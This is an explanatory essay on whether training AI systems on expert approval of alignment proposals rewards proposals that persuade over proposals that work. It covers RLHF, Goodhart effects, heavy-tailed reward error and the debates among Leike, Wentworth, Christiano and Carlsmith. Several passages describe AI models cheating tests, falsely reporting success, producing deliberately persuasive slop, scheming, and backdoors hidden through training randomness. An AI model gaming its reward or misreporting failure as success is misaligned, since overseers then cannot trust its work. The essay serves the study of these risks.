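# Training AI researchers on human approval of their alignment proposals

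## How human approval becomes a training reward

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. One plan for aligning systems more capable than today's is to have AI do a growing part of the research, which requires training a model to be good at it. For work without an answer key, developers usually have people rate the model's output and reward the model for high ratings. Here the output is an alignment proposal, which is a written plan for making an AI system behave as intended or for an experiment toward that end. This training rewards the model for proposals that its judges find convincing. Researchers disagree about whether the model also learns to write proposals that would work.

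Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. She gives the idea to a language model, which writes two plans for a first experiment. Plan A lists its models and datasets, and includes a daily schedule for the week and a confident justification for every choice. Plan B is clumsier, but it includes a check that the test prompts and ordinary prompts have the same length and tone, since a difference in style could by itself change the chatbot's behaviour. An expert reads both plans, overlooks the fact that plan A lacks this check, and prefers plan A. Training then makes plans like A more likely and plans like B less likely, even though nobody has run either experiment.

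The two plans are made up, but the set-up is close to a real one. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given research idea. They took about 360 ideas from two programmes that train alignment researchers. Each plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly, and one person had to be able to finish the work in about a week. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for a human expert. It wrote a critique of each plan and then scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 represented the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 that of a world-class one. When Ye and Benton trained directly on these scores, the average rose by 18 points. They instructed the grader to be suspicious of the plans' claims, but it saw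 only the text, and a plan could score well without its experiment having to work.

### From a preference to a reward

The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it where they cannot write down a formula for what they want, so they collect people's preferences as what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a "proxy signal". It runs in four steps:

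1. The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, such as two plans for the same research idea.
2. A judge picks the better one, or gives each a score.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict how the judge would rate an output that the judge has never read.
4. The first model writes many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the first model toward the kind that scored well.

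The third step exists because judges are slow. Ye and Benton used on the order of 100,000 gradings to train directly on expert scores. At half an hour per plan, a human expert would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to grade that many.

Fitting the reward model is a problem in statistics. The common choice, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning comparisons into a ranking. The reward model gives each output a number r, and the chance that the judge prefers plan A to plan B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

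P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the two plans have equal scores, the judge should be equally likely to pick either. If plan A's score is 1 higher, the judge should pick it about 73% of the time; if it is 3 higher, about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. In the example above, the expert's choice raises r_A and lowers r_B. The missing check does not affect the calculation, because the expert did not react to it.

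Some reward models work without pairs. Ye and Benton used a second instance of Haiku 4.5, which read a plan, reasoned about it and wrote a score. They taught it the expert's standards by either putting guidance drawn from the expert's critiques into its prompt or fine-tuning it on the critiques.

The fourth step uses the scores to change the model. Ye and Benton used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each output with others written for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four plans for one idea and the reward model scores them 70, 60, 50 and 40. The average is 55, so the plans differ from it by +15, +5, −5 and −15. After rescaling these differences, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the wording of the first two plans slightly more probable and that of the last two slightly less, with the largest changes for the best and worst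 plans. Over hundreds of updates, the model starts to write a different sort of plan. Many pipelines also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting version, since a reward model's predictions are most reliable on outputs like those the judge has already rated.

### Three quantities and two gaps

People can mean three things when they call a plan "good". Its true quality is how well it would serve its purpose if someone carried it out. The judge's rating is how good the judge thinks it is after reading it. The predicted rating is the reward model's estimate of the judge's rating, and in ordinary RLHF it is the only one of the three that directly affects the model being trained.

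Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the true quality of programs written by a model, human judges' verdicts on them, and an automatic training reward based on how the judges worked. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (small checks that run the program on a known input), of which there were 34 on average. The judges were students who had ten minutes per program. In a pilot study, such judges typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own and went by the results, so the researchers gave the reward to programs that passed the two simplest tests. The reward's correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which was nearly as high as the 0.63 between two human judges. But the verdicts' correlation with real correctness was 0.49, so the judges were a mediocre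 guide to whether a program worked.

If all three quantities sit on one scale, the distance between what training pushes up and what developers want splits into two parts:

predicted rating − true quality = (predicted rating − judge's rating) + (judge's rating − true quality)

Suppose the reward model predicts a rating of 80 for plan A, the expert would give it 74, and it deserves 45. The reward model's error is 6 points and the expert's is 29, for a total of 35.

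Better reward modelling aims to reduce the gap between the rating the reward model predicts and the rating the judge would give. Otherwise the gap tends to grow, because training finds outputs that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the predicted rating keeps climbing while the judge's rating falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is regular enough that researchers have fitted a scaling law to it. To counter it, Ye and Benton paused training at intervals, collected fresh critiques from the expert and retrained the reward model on them. In the alignment setting, this achieved the full improvement of training directly on expert scores, with a tenth of the expert gradings.

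But they measured that improvement by the expert's own score. If Opus 4.5 overlooks a missing control, a reward model that imitates it perfectly will too. Ye and Benton say they study cases where experts can still judge well but are too few or too slow. Much research on reward models shares this design. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, a much larger reward model replaces the human labellers, and its scores are treated as the truth. Researchers can learn a good deal about the first gap from such experiments, but can't detect the second, because the experiments define it as zero.

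Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help much either. When Opus 4.1 graded one short story repeatedly in a companion experiment, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaging sixteen independent gradings would cut that to about 1 point, but it would not remove a blind spot common to all sixteen. Human judges have such blind spots. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people short of time miss subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

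Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Wen and colleagues apply it to human approval in RLHF. The effect can occur even if nothing is trying to deceive the judge. A plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the judge erred in its favour, and choosing the highest-rated plans selects for both. In the simplest statistical model, quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, and on average half of the top-rated plan's lead over the rest is error. This model assumes that the supply of plans stays the same, but training makes the problem worse by changing the supply. If a style of writing reliably gets higher ratings than its quality warrants, the model produces more of it in the next round.

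### Outcomes that nobody can safely observe

In the programming experiment, the researchers could always run the remaining unit tests. Alignment proposals have no equivalent check for the outcome that matters most, which is how a more capable system behaves after deployment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that nobody can safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the more capable system. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that evaluations like Petri, its open-source tool for auditing models, are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

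How well human approval works as a reward depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum. At one end are checkable tasks, which they call "crisp". Writing the code for an experiment is crisp because the code either runs or fails, and experts agree on which. Other tasks lack a written standard, but people's ratings still make a sound reward. For example, nobody can define exactly what makes something a photograph of a bus, but people recognise one reliably. Hard-to-supervise tasks lack clear success criteria, and human judgement errs on them in systematic ways. An example is deciding whether an experiment on a small model with a deliberately implanted flaw is good evidence that next year's system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

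A single proposal usually mixes the two kinds. A week of work would settle whether plan A's code runs and whether the chatbot's behaviour differs between the two sets of prompts, but not whether a difference in this chatbot is evidence about a far more capable one. Ye and Benton asked for plans that yield the most information toward the research idea's goals per unit of time, so the grading criterion includes that harder judgement, and the grader combines it with everything else into one number.

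Wen and colleagues note that researchers typically establish true quality by asking several experts and giving them all the time they need. This is reasonable for a reading-comprehension question, but it fails by definition on a hard-to-supervise task, because careful experts share the error. Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, to illustrate how long a shared error can last. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and then special relativity in 1905. They could tolerate the delay, but alignment researchers might learn of a comparable mistake only after someone had relied on it to deploy a dangerous system.

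Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often experts misjudge alignment work, so the size of the second gap is still unknown. Their evidence comes from the history of science and from the mistakes that current models make in research, and they grant that people still catch many of those mistakes fairly easily. They also accept that researchers can test alignment methods on today's weaker models, where failures are visible and the stakes are low. Such tests reduce the uncertainty, but someone must still decide whether a method that works on a weak model will work on a strong one, and that decision is hard to supervise.

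AI systems already do a large share of the research at the companies that build them. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, but did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, though researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. In September, people at OpenAI still judged which ideas to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

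## The case that approval training selects for persuasion

On one view, expert approval can't be used to train an AI alignment researcher, because experts have blind spots and the reward would pass their mistakes on to the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed this as a puzzle in 2025 in a reply to Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher who had proposed handing alignment research over to AI systems.

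The puzzle is set in 2020. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, believes that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will arrive around 2050. It wants an AI that would tell it honestly if this belief came from groundless thinking and social conformity. It may train the AI only on its own material, not on MIRI's. Whenever it holds an essay contest about its own mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who reassures them that AI is even less of a risk than they thought. The puzzle is how the foundation could use those verdicts to get an AI with better opinions than its own.

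Yudkowsky argues that people can train a model to produce a solution if they can recognise one, but that the foundation can't. If it trains a model on its prize decisions anyway, the model gets better at writing reassuring essays. He added that MIRI would have the same problem with its own judges, so the problem doesn't depend on who was right about 2050.

The contest is hypothetical, and its judges are unusually bad: they always err in the same direction, so the correct essay reliably loses. Judges who err in different directions would do less damage. Clymer agreed that training models to tell people what they want to hear would fail, and proposed basing most of the reward on tasks with checkable answers instead.

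### Hiring an expert without being one

John Wentworth had reached a similar conclusion in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince anyone in the room that this is impossible. A well-meaning expert might ignore the nonsense and deliver something useful, but an expert who delivers something that looks right and hides the problems also gets paid. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, and that their ignorance would limit the results more than any weakness in the AI.

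Wentworth thinks the sketch understates the client's problem, because a real expert is already in the room, whereas clients first have to find one. He borrows an observation from the programmer Paul Graham that a company whose managers have no taste can't hire good designers, since it can't judge their portfolios. RLHF has a similar problem, because judges who can't tell expert writing on alignment from inexpert writing can't reliably reinforce the expert writing. They also won't notice that they have failed, so they can't use the usual remedy of seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

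One of Wentworth's examples involves no deceit. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their manager concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, although the answer has nothing to do with whether anyone will be happy. Wentworth expects many people to spot this mistake, but he expects mistakes in practice to be subtler.

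People pay for intellectual work that they couldn't have done themselves, and much of it turns out well. A critical review posted under Wentworth's essay similarly objects that ideas are easier to understand than to invent, since otherwise even someone who had solved alignment could never convince anyone else. Wentworth's later position is narrower and harder to dismiss. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he grants that many properties of a system may be easy to verify. A single property is enough to block outsourcing if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. For an alignment proposal, that property might be whether its results carry over to a more capable system.

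His remedy is for the client to learn more. He thinks partial knowledge helps in proportion to how much the client has, so better judges give a better reward, though perhaps never one good enough for the hardest questions.

What such a client receives is often called "slop", which in this debate means work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong in a way that takes effort to find. The word ordinarily refers to AI-generated content with visible faults, such as hands with extra fingers. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) quotes a scenario of Wentworth's in which slop, rather than scheming, leads to catastrophe. A lab builds an AI that speeds up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person. The AI returns slop, which the lab can't test without building the superintelligence. The lab's staff, who have only worked on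 weaker systems, believe the answer and go ahead.

Demski, an alignment researcher, had been asking language models for proofs and getting arguments in which one step assumed what he wanted to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him, and he took longer to find the flaws in proofs from OpenAI's o1. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so the example is dated. Proofs are also a favourable case because, as Demski points out, a user can ask for a version that a computer can check. There is no such version of a judgement about what an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

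A commenter replied that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. Its ideas for improving itself would be as bad as its ideas about safety, so the commenter asked why it would ever become dangerous. Demski answers that developers can quickly test a self-improvement idea for its immediate effects and throw away the failures, which leaves the ideas whose faults show up late. He had watched a developer call a new coding tool magic after trying a few simple examples, then lose enthusiasm over the next few hours. The developer decided that the tool's makers had tuned it to the examples people try first. Demski expects later systems to impress people for days or weeks, and some faults to take months or years to surface. That is a lot to extrapolate from one developer's experience, but the mechanism is plausible, since people giving feedback can only correct the faults they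 have already noticed.

### Counting the proposals that persuade

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, published *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposed building an AI just good enough at alignment research to help find better methods. Leike's hope depended on people being able to recognise good proposals. In the discussion that followed, one participant objected that rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. The participants then tried to estimate by counting how serious this problem is.

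There are 2^10,000 possible texts of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. Suppose, for illustration, that 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, that 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those proposals are correct and would lead to an aligned AI. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of finding a correct one, or about 1 in 10^30. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so the system needs another 100 bits of selection for correctness. Choosing the best of a thousand candidates supplies about 10 bits. Selecting further for appearance supplies none of the bits needed, because by assumption all 2^200 proposals already look promising.

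The argument is that each demanding condition added to a long text shrinks the set of texts that qualify by an enormous factor, so far fewer proposals both look good and are good than merely look good. More careful review helps, but on this view not enough. A participant guessed that 2^300 proposals might get past a judge in a training loop, 2^250 past a top researcher who thinks for a day, 2^200 past one who thinks for a month and 2^150 past one who thinks for five years. If 2^100 proposals were correct, even the five-year review would let through about a quadrillion persuasive but wrong proposals for each correct one.

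Another participant pointed out that the same count applies to human authors. Most texts a person could write that look like good alignment work are also wrong, yet people do sometimes produce good alignment work. The argument also gives the same answer however clever the judge or author is, which this participant took as a sign that it doesn't depend on what matters. A better way to estimate the danger would be to imagine delegating the research to a human sociopath with ordinary abilities and no interest in the truth.

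The defence was that people have more to go on than the finished text. Authors can examine the thinking that led to their proposals, and careful authors can lay it out for others, which helps because a whole train of thought is harder to fake than a conclusion. An AI, by contrast, may think so differently from a person that it can write a convincing human-style explanation more easily than it can reason that way. But this defence abandons the counting argument, because it depends on how authors arrive at their proposals, not on the number of possible texts.

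The participant who supplied the numbers had allowed for this. Authors don't draw texts at random, and researchers who are trying to find the truth reach only a tiny part of the 2^200 persuasive proposals, most of it among the 2^100 correct ones. A language model trained to imitate honest researchers should share some of their bias toward truth, and one participant argued that imitation alone would leave the field no worse off than it is now. Another noted that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking secure while being insecure.

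The count doesn't give the odds that an AI's proposal is correct, but it does show that proposals that look good can vastly outnumber correct ones, and that something other than approval has to ensure that the approved ones are correct. Leike conceded part of this. He wrote that ordinary RLHF should in principle be enough for his plan if people could be relied on never to accept a bad proposal, but he thought such reliability unlikely and put more hope in judges with AI assistance.

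### What selection by rating buys

How much damage approval does depends on how large the judges' errors are, how they relate to quality, and how often extreme ones occur. If quality and persuasive error again follow independent bell curves centred on zero, but with standard deviations of 1 and 2, then ratings, which are the sum of the two, have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated of 1,000 proposals scores about 7.25 on average. Quality and error contribute to that score in proportion to their variances, 1 and 4, so about 1.45 units come from quality and 5.8 from persuasive error.

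These widths are only slightly more pessimistic than one measured result. They imply a correlation of 0.45 between rating and quality, and Wen and colleagues measured 0.49 between their student judges' verdicts and whether a program worked.

Selection by rating improves quality here, and more selection improves it further, though slowly. But it is unreliable when a proposal has to be good enough in absolute terms. Suppose a plan works only if its quality is at least 3. About one plan in 740 meets that standard, so a batch of 1,000 has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing one, which someone who could see quality directly would find. The top-rated plan meets the standard only about 4% of the time, even though its rating of 7.25 gives the judge reason to think it does.

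The result gets worse if quality and persuasive error are negatively correlated. For example, an honest researcher may have to admit in a plan that nobody knows whether a result will carry over, and the admission may lower the plan's rating. In the model, a correlation of −0.5 exactly cancels the gain from choosing the top-rated plan. If the correlation is more negative than that, the top-rated plan is worse than an average one, and searching through more plans makes it worse still. Yudkowsky's foundation is in this position, because its judges mark essays down for being right.

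Even independent errors can eliminate the gain if very large ones are common enough. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, an error above 10 occurs in about one in 3.5 million plans. Suppose instead that errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x of 1 or more. An error above 10 then occurs in one plan in a hundred, and one above 100 in one plan in ten thousand. The top-rated of 1,000 such plans typically scores close to 40, and nearly all of that score is error.

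| Persuasive error | Quality gain, top-rated of 1,000 | Quality gain, top-rated of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, independent of quality | +1.45 | +2.2 |
| Bell curve, correlation −0.5 with quality | 0 | 0 |
| Bell curve, correlation −0.75 with quality | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | +0.08 | +0.003 |

The bottom row is an example of a general result proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The result describes how the average quality of outputs rated above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to what it would be without selection. If the error has a thin enough tail, as a bell curve does, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. With thin tails,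 huge errors are so rare that a very high rating more probably comes from a large error combined with some real quality. With heavy tails, it more probably comes from a single enormous error, which carries no information about quality.

The penalty for drifting from the starting version doesn't remove this danger. Developers usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can behave almost exactly like the starting version but very rarely produce an output whose reward vastly overstates its quality. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the measured drift approaches zero and quality doesn't improve. They don't claim that training must produce such a model, since many other ways of behaving also score well.

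The first evidence on whether real errors have heavy tails is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 short texts from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, with one ambiguous case. A search for strings that the medium-sized model overrated found only small gains. But neither random tokens nor chatbot text much resembles a research plan written to impress an expert, so the tails that matter here remain unmeasured. A score with a ceiling, like the 0-to-100 scale that Ye and Benton used, can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it can still behave that way within its range. The reassuring theorem also assumes that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

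### Misleading research without sabotage

These calculations apply even to a model that doesn't want to mislead anyone, and Bowkis and colleagues build their argument on this. They describe a programme in which each generation of AI helps researchers study the next. Its final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming. If the estimate looks good enough, the developer deploys that system, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that honest agents and diligent reviewers could find an assessment convincing when it is wrong. They set aside two other ways the programme could fail. A scheming AI could sabotage it, or the research could fail to find a solution, in which case people would know that they had none.

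Human research contains undetected errors too, but there is a reason to expect worse from AI trained on approval, because the training removes the errors that judges notice and leaves those they miss. For example, suppose human work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 out of 100. If a trained model doing the same work makes only 5 obvious errors and the same 20 subtle ones, reviewers find 6 or 7 out of 25, and their detection rate drops from 74% to about 26%.

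But the number of errors reviewers miss has also dropped, from 26 to about 19. A lower detection rate doesn't by itself make the approved work worse. The work gets worse only if training adds subtle errors as well as removing obvious ones. If the 20 subtle errors became 40, reviewers would miss about 37. This could happen wherever hiding a flaw is easier for a model than fixing it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make errors harder to spot over time. If they are right, their case against approval training is much stronger.

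AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. A research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Few human researchers would do that. This error is easy to fix once noticed, but models can also pick up on subtler clues that a reviewer might never check for, such as signs of who wrote a text. Later, a method for aligning a superintelligence may depend on concepts that people can't understand, and then no amount of review can find the errors.

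Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence from current models' behavior on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. These figures show that models sometimes present failure as success, but not that experts would be fooled, since the testers knew in advance that the tasks were impossible.

The remaining reasons concern bodies of research. Agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, and hurried reviewers miss more. Agents may also come to design the measures that other agents use to judge their progress, and a flaw in one measure would then affect everything that relies on it.

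Correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming, all relying on the same theory of how AI agents work. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper, taken alone, halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the chance down to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are therefore worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. Human researchers share theories as well, but copies of one model also share their weights, training data and often the reward model that trained them. Reviewers with the same blind spots could approve all ten papers without noticing that they depend on the same theory.

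## The case that judging proposals is easier than writing them

In 2022, Leike proposed building an AI just good enough to help with alignment research, acknowledging that people might never solve alignment on their own. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers. It could work faster and try many ideas at once, and a developer could get more of it by buying computing power, whereas experienced alignment researchers were scarce.

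The system wouldn't have to be fully aligned either. Later that year, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike described a system that wouldn't need an internet connection, long-term goals or memory that lasts between tasks. It could even fail to mention flaws it had detected, as long as people had another way to find them. People would distrust everything it wrote and throw away whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

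The plan has people judge proposals instead of writing them, so it saves effort only if judging is easier. Leike asked what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, but someone would still have to pick it out.

He thinks people can usually do this, because evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a chess game that they couldn't play nearly as well, and customers can compare phones that they couldn't build. Nutritional supplements are an exception. Buyers can't test them without a laboratory, and many of those on sale are poor.

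Leike's closest comparison to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes its authors 1,000 hours or more, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed on 94% of the papers rated highest. But agreement doesn't show that judges are right. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the judges' verdicts matched one another more closely than they matched the truth.

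### How reliable the judge has to be

In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike separated a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can tell good proposals from bad ones without help, or at least almost never accept a bad one. If that is true, approval reward is enough for his plan. The weak claim is that, with AI help, people are better at judging proposals than at writing them. Leike defended the weak claim and doubted the strong one, though he wasn't certain that it would be false for the first useful systems.

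But the weak claim only compares two skills. Someone can be much better at judging proposals than at writing them and still accept many bad ones, so their approval can still be a faulty reward. For the plan to work, AI help has to make judges about as reliable as they would already be if the strong claim were true. Leike hoped that AI assistants would do this by pointing out flaws that people miss.

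He also argued that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than missing a good one, because a developer can make up for missed proposals by generating more. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work. A lenient judge accepts nine of those 10, along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50 bad proposals. Only about 15% of the proposals she accepts would work. A strict judge accepts two of the 10 and one bad proposal, so two-thirds of those he accepts would work. If the model writes 4,500 proposals, the strict judge also accepts nine good ones, but with only four or five bad ones. Generating more proposals doesn't raise the lenient judge's 15%, because the bad proposals she accepts increase as fast as the good ones.

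This remedy works only if the strict judge rejects good proposals more or less at random. If he rejects every proposal based on an unfamiliar idea, and every working proposal is based on one, he will reject all the working ones, no matter how many the model writes.

The argument also assumes that the model isn't learning from the judge's verdicts. Suppose training on them raises the share of bad proposals the judge accepts from 0.1% to 2%. If 10 proposals in 1,000 still work, he accepts two of them and about 20 bad ones. If training also raises the number that work to 100, he accepts 20 of them and 18 bad ones. The asymmetry between judging and writing is therefore a better argument for choosing among a fixed model's proposals than for training the model on those choices. Training helps only if it improves the proposals fast enough to outweigh the model's growing ability to get bad ones accepted.

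Leike accepts that being strict means rejecting some good work. He imagines a model writing code that depends on a certain number being prime, where the model has a reliable intuition that the number is prime but can't give any evidence. Leike would throw the code away, because people can't distinguish it from code in which a deceptive model has hidden a bug. He thinks such losses are more acceptable in alignment research than in a commercial product, since alignment research doesn't compete directly in a market.

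### Short evaluations and long ones

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, thinks the danger depends on how long the judge spends. He wrote, in reply to the counting argument, that fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. He expects good work to quickly become easier than fooling the judge in a long evaluation where equally well-informed reviewers point out holes, though this depends on the kind of work.

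An expert who spends half an hour on the two plans for the chatbot experiment may be won over by plan A's schedule and confident tone. Over a month, other experts would ask whether the test prompts are longer than the ordinary ones, and then whether they differ in tone. Eventually it takes less effort to add the missing check than to keep inventing reasons for leaving it out.

Christiano gave no measurements, and replacing short evaluations with long ones would take far more expert time. If an expert spent a month on each of the 100,000 or so gradings that Ye and Benton used, the gradings would take more than 8,000 years of work, and their less labor-intensive method would still take more than 800. A developer would have to train mainly on short evaluations, where Christiano agrees that the judge is easier to fool, or let AI systems do most of the long ones, which would require establishing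 that the AI reviewers are reliable.

How much easier judging is than writing depends on the subject as well as the time. Christiano noted that in mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it, even without a formal statement of the problem, while in some other fields everything depends on complicated judgements. He put alignment "somewhere in the middle". Another participant replied that the fields where judging is easy all define precisely what they study, and that alignment doesn't. Christiano answered that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to come up with.

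They then argued about cryptography. A participant pointed out that cryptographers had to discover the attacks a cipher must withstand before anyone could judge one such as AES, a widely used encryption standard. The participant guessed that designing AES took only about a tenth as much effort as discovering those attacks, and noted that even then nobody could prove AES secure. Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. He thought many of the historical failures came from fairly obvious gaps that people would have investigated with cheap AI labour.

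The disagreement is partly about what counts as judging. An expert can assess a new cipher quickly because earlier cryptographers spent decades learning which attacks to check for. Alignment researchers have no comparable list, so for now judging a proposal includes working out what could go wrong with it.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Some alignment research is closer to physics and some is closer to philosophy. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can judge it. Some work can be judged by a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary science requires more judgement, for example about whether an experiment was well run and what its results mean. Scientists still have a good record of agreeing and making progress, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and formal mathematical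 methods. Progress is harder where these are less available, as in economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments.

Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy and in speculation about the distant future. Disagreements in these fields are widespread and persistent, so he trusts human judgement there much less.

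Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research empirical, and expects people to judge it about as well as they judge biology or physics. He points out that even Yudkowsky makes an exception to his pessimism for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, because people can see and verify the results. Conceptual alignment research includes working out how a future system might fail, developing methods that nobody can test yet, and writing safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe to deploy.

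Even when a computer can check a theorem about honest AI systems, people still have to judge whether the theorem's definition of honesty matches what they mean by the word. David Africa thinks AI can help to suggest formal definitions, but that people still have to judge whether a definition captures the right concern (*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, 2026). In March 2026 he expected this to remain true for at least 18 months.

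Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance in the everyday sense, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also move from conceptual to empirical. Some methods for supervising AI were conceptual when researchers proposed them in 2018, and became empirical once models were good enough to try them on.

Carlsmith therefore suggests automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve the judging of conceptual research. For instance, automated researchers could run many experiments on which kinds of AI assistance make human judges more accurate. He admits that such experiments are harder to run on philosophical questions, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare the judges' answers with, so researchers would have to rely partly on lessons from other fields.

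He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a system that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. They would still need to combine the evidence into a safety case, which is partly conceptual work. Companies want to automate biology and other sciences where work is hard to evaluate, so he expects them to invest in better evaluation, though it may come too late for alignment.

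Carlsmith also finds a weakness in Leike's argument that if people couldn't recognise a good proposal from an AI, they couldn't recognise one from a colleague either, and human research would be hopeless too. People don't judge a colleague's work by the text alone, because they usually also have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have much less evidence of this about a model. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer who trains on expert approval has to choose which experts to rely on.

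### Failures that appear only after deployment

A programmer who wrongly approves a piece of code often finds out by running it. Leike himself wasn't sure that judging code is easier than writing it when the judge can't run it first. If the code might be dangerous, people have to review it before running it, and he thought rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Leike also warned that people may find it much harder to judge outputs designed to fool them. For example, someone can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this could read malicious training code and miss the problem.

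In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, whereas testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Developers who want a model to make money can approach the direct test in stages, first rewarding the model for profits in a simulated market, then in a real one. Even a vague skill, such as choosing good research ideas, eventually affects a model's benchmark scores. Alignment may have no safe intermediate stages like these.

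Carlsmith paraphrases one reader of his essay as concluding from this that rewarding models for human approval would work for many tasks but not for alignment, because nobody can penalise a model once it has taken over.

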